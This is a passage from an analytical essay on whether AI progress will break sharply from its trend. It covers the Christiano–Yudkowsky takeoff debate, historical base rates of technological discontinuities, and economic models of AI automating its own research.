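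Caution about trends also does not mean assuming that today's limits will last. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes a 2013 forecast by Frey and Osborne, who expected computerisation to depend on programmers planning explicitly for every contingency. The forecast failed because Frey and Osborne assumed that the limits of existing software would last, and later methods removed the need for such planning.

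### Christiano's causal argument

A better defence of continuity would give a reason to expect it, as Christiano (2018) does in *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself. If many people want it, and the slightly worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will build that version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power as the better one. So AI should have large effects before it has overwhelming ones.

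Christiano also made the claim measurable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, several times the rate of recent decades.

The argument assumes that people work hard to improve what they value. If customers pay for usefulness, developers will keep looking for ways to increase it, and few large, easy gains will be left for one group to find all at once. Christiano applies the same reasoning to spending. If an AI system that could take over the world is worth building at some price, then six months earlier it was probably worth spending half as much on a system that could merely transform it. A quality that nobody is trying to improve can improve suddenly much more easily, which is why Christiano thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans is weak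 evidence about AI.

This is an independent ground for continuity. Someone who doubts it can check how many groups are competing, how much they spend and whether their earlier versions are useful. It also implies that continuity should fail under certain conditions. In an online conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano said rapid progress was easier on things that people had spent little on. He attributed the jump in computer Go with DeepMind's program AlphaGo to a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led. He thought the jump amounted to a few years of progress. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending leapt from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

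### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky denied that slightly worse versions of a technology must have only slightly smaller effects, though he did not deny that such versions come first. An AI system built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights has, in a sense, 95% of the technology, but it may not have 95% of the ability, or even 10% of the effect on the world. He could not think of a cryptocurrency that launched a year before Bitcoin with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions.

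His clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction. The multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. With a factor of 0.999, a reaction shrinks to about 0.005% of its initial size over 10,000 generations. With a factor of 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. The two reactions could happen in almost identical reactors, and every quantity in them changes continuously. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold, so a system that is mediocre at improving itself might come only days before one that is great at it.

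The Bitcoin and uranium examples show that we can't generally infer similar impact from similar technology. Yudkowsky said explicitly that he meant them to show this, and that he was not describing the one way things would go. They don't establish whether AI has such a threshold.

Christiano can reply that his argument concerns large, well-funded fields, and that Bitcoin's was neither at the start. That reply works only if we can say in advance what the field is. In 1903, few people were working on powered aeroplanes, but many were working on transport. Yudkowsky expects important inventions to come from odd prototypes at the edge of a large industry, where few others are looking. If an AI breakthrough came from a neglected method, a defender of continuity could say afterwards that the method had been its own uncrowded field. To avoid that, the defender has to name the field and the measure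 before the result is known.

Yudkowsky also accused *Takeoff speeds* of the circularity that others find in forecasts of a discontinuity. In his view, Christiano treats smooth progress as the default, shows that each argument for a jump might be wrong, and then returns to the default. One could defend a jump the same way by starting with it as the default. The accusation is only partly fair, because the essay does give a reason to expect smooth progress, which is competition. But it does apply wherever the essay sets aside an awkward case merely because AI might be different.

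### How to test the two views

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of the conversation looking for a prediction on which they disagreed. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky predicted strange events only at the end, so it was hard to see what would count against his view. Yudkowsky complained that too many events could fulfil Christiano's predictions. For example, Christiano expected AI to eventually double the productivity of AI research. Yudkowsky asked whether that would include a program that helped design a chip, which then let people write papers in half the time. Christiano answered that the whole field had to move twice as fast, after accounting for every real bottleneck.

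Christiano and Yudkowsky considered betting on Codex, a coding tool that OpenAI had just released. Christiano guessed that its value would climb quickly to somewhere below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if most programmers adopted it within two, and that he might bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's curve. Christiano didn't want that bet because only big jumps would surprise him, not a product that failed. Yudkowsky also worried that competition could hold down Codex's revenue even if the tool became far more useful.

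World output seemed a more promising measure. Christiano thought it very likely that output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that this would favour Christiano, provided the growth was clearly due to AI and not a rebound from a pandemic. But Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep output on its old trend until the world ended. As Christiano pointed out, Yudkowsky could not win the bet until then. The two views could therefore imply the same output for years, and differ only when it was too late to learn from the difference.

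In early 2022 Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. OpenAI and Google both reached it in summer 2025, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Because Yudkowsky's probability was about twice Christiano's, the result favours him by a factor of about two, or one bit of evidence. It is less clear what the result is evidence for, because the question was how soon AI would reach a certain level, and a steep but smooth trend could have got there too. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* had by then lost track of which underlying models of progress the two men disagreed about.

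*Continuity Assumptions* suggests that evidence of this size rarely changes anyone's mind, perhaps because researchers' intuitions about continuity come from a lifetime of scientific reasoning and clever people can usually reinterpret a single awkward result to fit them. If so, both sides need to say beforehand which measures they expect to stay smooth, and for how long.

### No free default

Each side tries to put the burden of proof on the other. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts it on anyone who says AI will never reach some worrying level, and *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* puts it on anyone who extends a curve without giving a cause. Neither side can win by calling its own forecast the default. In the small example, one person could say the default is continued doubling, another could say it is a repeat of the latest yearly gain, and each would accuse the other of predicting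 a change.

This doesn't make a break any more likely. Infinitely many rules fit the past data and then depart from the trend, at different times and in different directions. Someone who forecasts a twenty-year jump by 2030 has picked one of these rules, and the lack of proof that the trend will continue is no reason to prefer that one. Extrapolation has at least had modest success over short periods with technologies that were already improving. That track record is evidence that other evidence can outweigh, and how much is needed depends on how often comparable trends have broken.

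## How often technological trends have broken

The simplest independent reason to expect a break is that trends have broken before. A forecaster can use the rate of past breaks to estimate the chance that a trend that has been smooth so far will break next year, without knowing what would cause the break. Estimating that rate requires counting past breaks in a reasonable set of trends, which AI Impacts spent several years doing.

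### The AI Impacts count

AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions of technologies and trends that might have broken. People sent these in response to questions on Facebook and Quora, in conversation, and for a bounty, and the researchers found more by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. When the group described its method, about fifty suggestions still needed a full investigation. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) gives results for 37 trends, but the end of the post and the project's main page give 38, which is the number used for the percentages below.

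Ten events produced a robust break of more than a century, and five produced one of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 produced breaks of at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear for these breaks to count as robust. One event can break several trends, so AI Impacts also counted breaks trend by trend.

| Kind of break | Breaks found | Trends with at least one (of 38) | Trends with two or more |
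|---|---|---|---|
| All of ten years or more | 88 | 20 | 14 |
| Large (100 years or more) | 39 | 15 | 10 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 | 2 |

Large robust breaks occurred in 32% of the trends. They made up only 1.4% of new data points in an average trend but 14% of its total progress.

AI Impacts also calculated that an average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large robust break each year. This figure averages each trend's own rate, so a record of one century counts as much as a record of forty. Dividing the total number of breaks by the total years across all trends gives about 0.02%. For example, if one trend has a single break in 100 years and another has none in 1,900, the average of their rates is 0.5% a year, while pooling their years gives 0.05%. The pooled figure depends heavily on how many ancient centuries with poor data a researcher includes, so the average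 is probably the better guide to a modern technology.

The size of every break depends on the earlier rate of progress. The researchers calculated that rate as the average gain between the first and last points of the relevant stretch, instead of fitting a line to all the points, and used their judgement to decide where the stretch began. Suppose a measure stood at 10 units in 1900, 22 in 1940 and 30 in 1950. The rate is 0.4 units a year if the trend starts in 1900 and 0.8 if it starts in 1940. A sudden jump of 60 units is then worth 150 years of progress at the first rate, which is a large break, or 75 years at the second, which is a moderate one. Grace found breaks in all ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and in about half of the twenty that kept one shape. Some of the 88 breaks probably reflect a poorly fitted trend more than an unusual invention.

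A bigger problem is that the group was looking for trends that had broken, so its percentages are too high for trends in general. Suppose there are 1,000 technological measures, and 20 of them (2%) have had a large break. Breaks are memorable, so people suggest 12 of those 20 but only 26 of the other 980. The sample then has 38 trends, and 12 of them (32%) broke. That is the same rate as in the real study, although the true rate in this example is 2%.

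AI Impacts therefore describes its result as "a loose upper bound" on how often similar trends break. But the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history, so they may have missed some breaks. Grace also reports that they found many breaks where they had not been looking for one, and came to think breaks were more common than they had previously thought, "though still not that common". Grace listed a more random sample among the things still to do.

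Even within the sample, the rate depends heavily on what a trend measures. AI Impacts classed sixteen trends as features of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these had 73 of the 88 breaks, 32 of them large. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, and these had two breaks in total, neither large. This roughly fits Christiano's argument about competition, since people work harder on a product's purpose than on its incidental features, though there were only six such trends. The sample's two AI trends don't help much in deciding which group AI belongs in. Neither the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 nor the error rate in an image-recognition contest had a break of ten years, and the error rate had only two years of earlier data.

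### From a yearly rate to a probability

If the chance of a break is q each year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next, the chance of at least one break in n years is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a trend has a 1% chance of breaking each year, its chance of lasting ten years without a break is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so the chance of at least one break is about 9.6%. Adding the ten yearly chances gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts a decade with two breaks twice.

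The 1% rate is illustrative. It is ten times the average rate AI Impacts found for large robust breaks, in a sample that favoured breaks, so it is on the high side for jumps worth a century of progress. It may be closer for jumps worth ten or twenty years, which matter more to most AI forecasts. The last column of the table shows how strong further evidence must be to raise the ten-year chance to 50%. A figure of 100 means the evidence must be 100 times more likely to appear if a break is coming than if one is not.

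| Chance per year | Within ten years | Within thirty years | Evidence needed for an even chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.6% | about 500 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | about 100 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | about 9.5 |

Someone who starts from the 1% rate can reach an even chance of a discontinuity with one good piece of evidence or a few weak ones, while someone who starts from 0.1% needs about ten times as much evidence.

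By the same arithmetic, breaks can be common across many trends even when each trend is unlikely to break. With a 0.1% chance a year, a given trend has a 1% chance of breaking within ten years, but among a hundred independent trends the chance that at least one breaks is 63%. Real trends are not independent. For example, four of the ten events behind large robust breaks came from three trends, all about the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

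### Smaller jumps in electronic components

Progress looks much jumpier when smaller steps are counted. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. For a capability such as the clock speed of memory chips, they found the level reached by the top 1% of each year's products and defined the frontier as the highest such level so far. They counted a substantial advance when the frontier rose by a factor of more than about 1.26 between one usable year and the next, and they grouped advances in consecutive years into a single episode.

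The first analysis was a close study of 29 hand-picked capabilities. Of 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. That share stayed between 72% and 83% with thresholds anywhere from 1.12 to 2 times. In 73 three-year windows that each opened with an advance, the first year supplied an average of 79.3% of the three-year improvement, measured in logarithms.

These figures show that the frontier did not advance by large, steady amounts each year, but they are weaker evidence of sudden change than they seem. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong found 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations, or about 11%. If advances occurred independently at that rate, 89% of them would be followed by a year without one, so most episodes would be short. Every three-year window also begins with a large gain, so the next two years will usually look slow by comparison.

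An advance in this study is also usually far smaller than a ten-year break. A gain of 1.26 times in one year is a ten-year break only if the measure had been growing by about 2.1% a year or less, so that the gain would have taken at least eleven years. If the measure had been doubling every two years, a gain of 1.26 times is about eight months of progress, less than a normal year's. A ten-year break would then require a 45-fold gain in one year. The 11% rate is therefore not an estimate of how often breaks occur, even though both studies describe sudden progress.

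M'Hamdi and Jeong then examined whether market conditions help predict an advance. A basic model used four facts about the frontier's own history, and a richer one added twenty indicators, including measures of competition between manufacturers and the mix of products on sale. They trained both on earlier years and tested them on later ones. The richer model was worse than the basic one at ranking years with an advance above years without one in 15 of 19 test years. When it put the chance of an advance between 20% and 30%, advances followed only 10.7% of the time, so forecasting the overall frequency of 11% would have been more accurate. The records lacked prices and quantities sold, which might have helped.

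Other studies have also found that products improve unevenly. M'Hamdi and Jeong report that Sood and Tellis (2005) followed 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance rose in steps, with little improvement in between, instead of along a single S-curve. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) counted any improvement as a step, "however small". A technology can improve in steps of that kind and still stay close to its trend line.

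### Whether breaks come at a steady rate

The 9.6% figure assumes that a break is equally likely every year, whatever happened before. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. Yin and Wang collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconducting materials, protein structures, Formula 1 racing and 385 AI tasks, and marked every attempt that beat the previous best.

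If each attempt had the same chance of setting a record, the number of records would grow in proportion to the number of attempts. If attempts were random draws from a fixed range of quality, the hundredth would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of being the best so far, and a thousand attempts would produce only about 7.5 records. All nine fields fell between these two patterns. Records also came in clusters, and the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the remaining time until the next tended to be.

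Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which a solution has many components. Occasional radical attempts replace all of them at once, while incremental attempts try to improve one component of the best existing solution. After each success, the search moves on to another component, which may still be easy to improve, so one record tends to lead to more. Once every component is good, both kinds of attempt mostly fail, and the next record takes a long time.

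If breaks behave like this, a single yearly rate is too high for a trend that has gone a long time without a break and too low for one that has just had one. It would also be a poor guide to any particular trend, because the number of records varied between tasks far more than it would if records occurred independently. But Yin and Wang measured waits in attempts, not years, so a field that makes more attempts each year could wait less time for a record. They also counted every record, and most records are far less than a decade ahead of trend.

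There is less evidence on larger jumps. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a break. This suggests that a break often begins a longer period of fast progress, though Grace called it a quick observation that needed checking. Only 2 of the 12 trends with a large robust break had a second break of the same size, partly because the method starts a new trend after a run of fast progress and so no longer counts further fast progress as surprising. In electronic components, M'Hamdi and Jeong found no clear pattern in the timing of advances once they had allowed for slow changes in the rate.

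### Forecasting when a break is possible

Economists have dealt with this problem for longer, because interest rates and prices change regime fairly often. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) remark that if breaks occurred in the past, "surely they could also happen in the future", and they base their forecasting method on this idea.

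It first divides the record into regimes and estimates the coefficients of each. It then treats those coefficients as draws from a common distribution. If past regimes were similar, this distribution is narrow and the next regime will probably resemble them. The more they differed, the vaguer the forecast has to be. Finally, it estimates p, the chance that the series stays in its present regime from one month to the next. The chance of no break in h months is pʰ, the same calculation as for the 1% rate. The forecast is a weighted average of what would happen without a break and with breaks at each possible date, using new coefficients from the common distribution after each break.

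Pesaran and colleagues applied this to the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997, or roughly one every eight years, and forecast the next five years. Their typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for forecasts that used the whole record without allowing for breaks and 2.00 for forecasts from a moving five-year window. The advantage was clearest after 2000, when the rate fell sharply and a forecast that assumed the latest regime would last did badly. This is one test on one series, and it happened to include what looks like another break. Pesaran and colleagues expect forecasts that ignore breaks to do well when there is plenty of data from the present regime and a new break is very unlikely within the forecast period.

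Most technological trends have had fewer than six breaks, so forecasters have to use data from other technologies as well. Sood and colleagues did this for 25 technologies, including kinds of lighting, printer and car battery. Their model predicts the size of the next step and the wait before it by combining a technology's own record with the pattern in the others. The forecast for a new technology is close to the general pattern, and the technology's own history counts for more as steps accumulate. When they held back the latest five years of data as a test, the model predicted those years better than smooth curves did, including the exponential curve behind Moore's law. They also found that technologies with long waits tend to have large steps.

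In both methods, allowing for a break mostly widens the range of the forecast. The Treasury bill model gave more weight to outcomes that were unlikely under the latest regime, including the 2001 fall in rates, but it did not predict that rates would fall.

### What a base rate can justify

This kind of reasoning is not circular. Someone convinced that AI will stay on its trend can still accept the counts of past breaks, because they come almost entirely from technologies such as ships, bridges and components, and could have been zero.

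The argument from past breaks also assumes that breaks will keep happening about as often as they have so far. This is ordinary induction, applied to the frequency of breaks instead of the pace of progress. Hume's doubt about induction is no stronger here than it is for extrapolation, so a critic who trusts extrapolation needs a specific reason to distrust base rates. One possible reason is that breaks may have become rarer. Grace counted nine events since 1900 that caused robust breaks, and seven of them had happened by 1960.

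Goodman's difficulty arises again here, because a forecaster must choose which past trends to count. Product features, measures of overall performance and the two AI trends give very different rates, and the counts don't show which of these a new AI measure resembles. The base rate is therefore uncertain, but a doubter and a believer can argue about it without either assuming the answer.

The chance that a given measure will break from its trend within ten years might be 1%, or perhaps as much as 10%, depending on the size of the break and the class of trends. A forecast that rules out a break is therefore overconfident. But these odds alone give no reason to think that AI in particular will leave its trend, or that it will do so by 2030, and a forecaster would need evidence about AI to expect either.

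*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a large break in AI progress. It found none that convincingly raised the chance of one above what it called "the extremely low base rate for all technologies". According to its wiki, AI Impacts published the review in February 2018 and last updated it in May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT was released.

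One argument for discontinuous progress in AI was that a developer who builds one human-level system can quickly make many copies. AI Impacts replied that this is true of almost all software, and that new copies normally replace something only slightly worse. Another argument was that steady technical progress might cross a threshold beyond which AI suddenly becomes far more valuable. AI Impacts answered with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the speed of guns might jump while their value for money barely changed.

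Several of the replies rely on the base rate. For example, AI Impacts answered the suggestion that intelligence might depend on one simple discovery by saying that people have discovered many simple things and breaks are still rare. At the time, it had verified only about five breaks of more than ten years. By April 2020 Grace was reporting fifteen events with robust breaks, which weakens those replies somewhat. AI Impacts called the question open. The findings it said would change its mind included a substantial break in recent AI progress, on a measure that people had already been trying to improve, and quantitative models of AI's feedback loop that implied very fast growth.

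## Predicting a break from a change in its causes

A base rate treats AI as one trend among many, but a forecaster who knows what drives a particular trend can often do better. Suppose a town's water use has grown by 2% a year for decades, in line with its population, and a large paper mill is about to open there. Nobody would forecast next year's use from the old curve alone. Water use depends on the number of people and businesses in the town and how much they use. That relation still holds, but the mill will add a large new user, so the relation implies a break in the trend. Anyone who doubts this forecast can check its premises by reading the water bills and visiting the mill.

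### The Lucas critique and Moore's law

The best-known warning against extending a curve after its causes have changed comes from the economist Robert Lucas, who wrote in 1976 about the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data in which unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. As Yudkowsky retells the story in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the data came from a time when the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When it gave up that goal to push unemployment lower, employers and workers began to plan for continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. Lucas's general point, which economists call the Lucas critique, was that a past pattern may depend on the policy of the time. To predict the effects of a new policy, economists should model what the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

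The critique can be used to tell when to distrust a curve, but not to predict which way the curve will bend. Yudkowsky's example of Moore's law does suggest a direction. Kurzweil's chart showed computers improving at the same pace while $1,000 machines became as powerful as a human brain, and then a billion times as powerful. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend the trend that far, since human engineers had produced it and minds of that power would be doing the work by then. Kurzweil answered, off the cuff, that superintelligent machines were exactly what would keep Moore's law going.

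Yudkowsky thinks this gets the causes backwards. Chips improve because engineers solve problems, and a doubling time of 18 months reflects how fast human engineers solve them. If the designers thought a million times faster, they would do 18 months of thinking in 47 seconds. The next doubling would still take 18 months only if chips became vastly harder to design just as the designers sped up, and nobody has a reason to expect that coincidence. Engineers also have to build factories and run experiments, so the doubling would take longer than 47 seconds. Yudkowsky claims only that the new pace would be well above the old one.

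Someone who expects Moore's law to continue unchanged can still accept that engineers' thinking helps produce better chips, so the argument is not circular. But it remains hypothetical until someone shows that faster designers are coming.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this in 2008, objected to the method. Nobody can measure the "difficulty" of chip design directly, as they can count transistors, and it is easy to invent abstractions that give whatever answer one likes. Hanson wanted people to test new abstractions on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. Psychologists have also found that people who imagine the details of a project, which in one experiment was Christmas shopping, predict its completion less accurately than people who just ask how long similar projects took. Yudkowsky replied that this year's shopping is much like last year's, and that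 such comparisons work less well when the causes have changed. That seems right, but it doesn't remove Hanson's worry. A causal model full of unmeasured quantities can produce almost any curve, so the reliability of its forecast depends on how well those quantities can be measured.

### When AI does AI research

In AI, research labour is the input that might change. People have done most AI research so far, and their number grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI systems did the research, the supply of labour would depend on how good those systems were, and the research would improve them further.

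Economists who study this start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, for instance how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power, or compute. L is the amount of research labour, δ is a constant, and λ is the return to more research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

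Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* substitutes this into Jones's equation and gets

dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β

where k absorbs the constants. The feedback exponent r is above 1 if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of the work. The table shows what happens when A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year.

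| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | unbounded |

With r = 0.8, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r = 1.2, it is superexponential, and A goes to infinity at the end of the fifth year. After one year the three cases are still close together, and noisy data could easily hide the difference. A forecaster therefore has to estimate λ and β rather than simply watch for the explosion to start.

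Nobody expects A to become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that each cycle of the loop takes time, since researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next. Growth can reach infinity at a definite date only if that time shrinks towards zero, which seems very unlikely. Progress would still go through a regime change on the more plausible path that the paper describes, in which it accelerates as machines take over from people, settles into a faster exponential, and finally levels off.

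The size of the increase in research labour matters as well as the exponent. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a day of research takes an AI system about 500,000. If expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's, that gives about 20 million researchers, though the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands. Such a large one-off increase in labour could put progress well above its old trend even if r were below 1 and the acceleration later faded.

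### Estimating the exponent

If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort has grown, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. In Jones's model this means

λ ÷ β = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Many papers use r for this ratio instead of for the exponent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, shows that if β is positive, λ/β is above 1 exactly when 1 + λ − β is above 1. It describes the evidence as inconclusive but recommends preparing for values above 1.

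The main estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), published by Epoch AI. They measured labour by counting the distinct authors publishing in a field. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of λ/β as 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. Averaging over the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r = 1.39. The 90% intervals for the ratio are wide, starting at 0.38, 0.73 and 1.07, so only one of the three excludes values below 1, where the loop fizzles out.

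The average for λ is also surprisingly high. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas Jones's model normally has λ at 1 or below because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Capping λ at 1 without changing β would lower r to 0.99, though refitting the model would probably change β too. Counting authors may miss people in neighbouring fields whose work helped, or include people whose work didn't.

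Improvements in software currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r = 1.39, each doubling after full automation would take about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. The calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power or data.

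Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also simulates what happens after AI systems take over AI research. It assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power, and then holds computing power fixed. Software would then have to improve twice as fast as before just to keep overall AI progress on its old trend.

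### Whether computing power would hold research back

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If progress is limited by how many experiments can be run, millions of extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run theirs.

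How long the queue gets depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Economists often describe two inputs with a formula like this, where L is labour, C is compute, both start at 1 and ρ measures how easily one replaces the other:

pace of progress = (½·L^ρ + ½·C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, each input can become a bottleneck. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI systems. As L grows, its term shrinks toward zero, leaving (½)^(−5), or 32, so unlimited intelligence would speed up software progress only about 30 times. This limit is very sensitive to ρ. With equal weights, it is 4 for ρ = −0.5 and about 1,000 for ρ = −0.1.

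Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of this parameter. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from how AI companies' use of labour and computing power varied with the relative prices of the two, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). According to Chan and colleagues, the answer depends on how large useful experiments have to be. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it might if researchers can learn enough from small ones. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, but other methods seem to help only at large scale.

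Another reason for caution is that the estimates of r come from years in which computing power grew very fast, so they may be too high for a period in which it grows more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that new algorithms for the first stage of training improved efficiency by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Some of what looks like software progress may therefore have needed growing computing power to be of any use.

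A bottleneck of this kind could stop an explosion without preventing a break. If software improved 30 times faster than before, it would be ten years ahead of its old trend after about four months.

### How much AI speeds up research now

By September 2026, AI systems were doing a large part of the work at the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI developer Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

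These figures show that the input is changing, but not how much faster research is going. An engineer who produces ten times as much code may still have to wait for the same experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much each improvement in AI adds to research productivity, and how much it would have to add for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power.

They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. A system's score rises by one point when software becomes about 15% more efficient. Research effort and software efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year, so 15% more effort has eventually made software about 15% more efficient. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must make research at least 15% more productive, enough to produce the next point.

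Anthropic's best generally available model gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. To reach the threshold of 15% a point, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over that period. At the start of the period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, or 9% a point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% a point.

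The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when one counts every stage of development. With that figure, their formula gives a threshold of about 7%, which 9% would exceed. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises.

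Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. The 9% is an average over a period when AI went from being little use in research to doing much of it, so the latest point may be worth considerably more than the first. Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions also suggest that the loop is getting stronger. Its models' choices beat human researchers' 50% of the time in 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

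### Gradual automation

Christiano accepts that AI could drive runaway growth but doesn't think this implies a sudden jump. In an exchange described in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. AI's ability to improve itself would then increase in stages, and the trend would change gradually instead of breaking. Yudkowsky, again citing nuclear chain reactions, replies that the gap between mediocre and great might be only days.

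Astral Codex Ten finds it more natural to think of people and AI systems as sharing the work. Shortly before a discovery needs no human labour, it might need a thousandth of an hour, so removing that last bit would make little difference. Anthropic's figures so far support Christiano's view that there are intermediate stages. They also suggest that these stages can pass quickly, since the share of lightly supervised work rose by 25 percentage points in five months. Even a gradual change in the input can put a measure years ahead of its old trend, but people would see it coming.

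### Diminishing returns and other obstacles

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) gives several reasons to doubt that such growth would last. One is that good ideas become harder to find. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put in far more labour and capital.

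The feedback equation already includes diminishing returns, as β, and the outcome depends on how large β is compared with λ. Thorstad's semiconductor example is less discouraging on this point than it looks. If research productivity fell 18-fold while progress stayed steady, effort must have risen 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, Moore's law doubled the number of transistors on a chip about 21 times. The ratio of λ to β was therefore about 5. If research effort had grown in proportion to the chips' own power, it would have far outpaced the growing difficulty. Effort grew more slowly than that because chips could do little of the work of designing and making better chips.

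This also partly answers AI Impacts, which points out that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate anything. For example, better chips have long helped engineers design better chips without causing explosive progress. Chan and colleagues reply that AI differs in how much of the work it could take over. A loop in which the product does 2% of the work on its successor is much weaker than one in which it does all the work. This difference is a reason to treat AI as a possible exception, but only once AI systems do nearly all the work, including the parts that are hardest to automate.

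The last parts matter because they can become bottlenecks, as Thorstad argues. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as it was, the whole process is only ten times faster. Training runs can take three months or more, and new chip factories take years. Companies can avoid some of these delays, for example by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. A tenfold speed-up would still be a very large break if it lasted for a few years.

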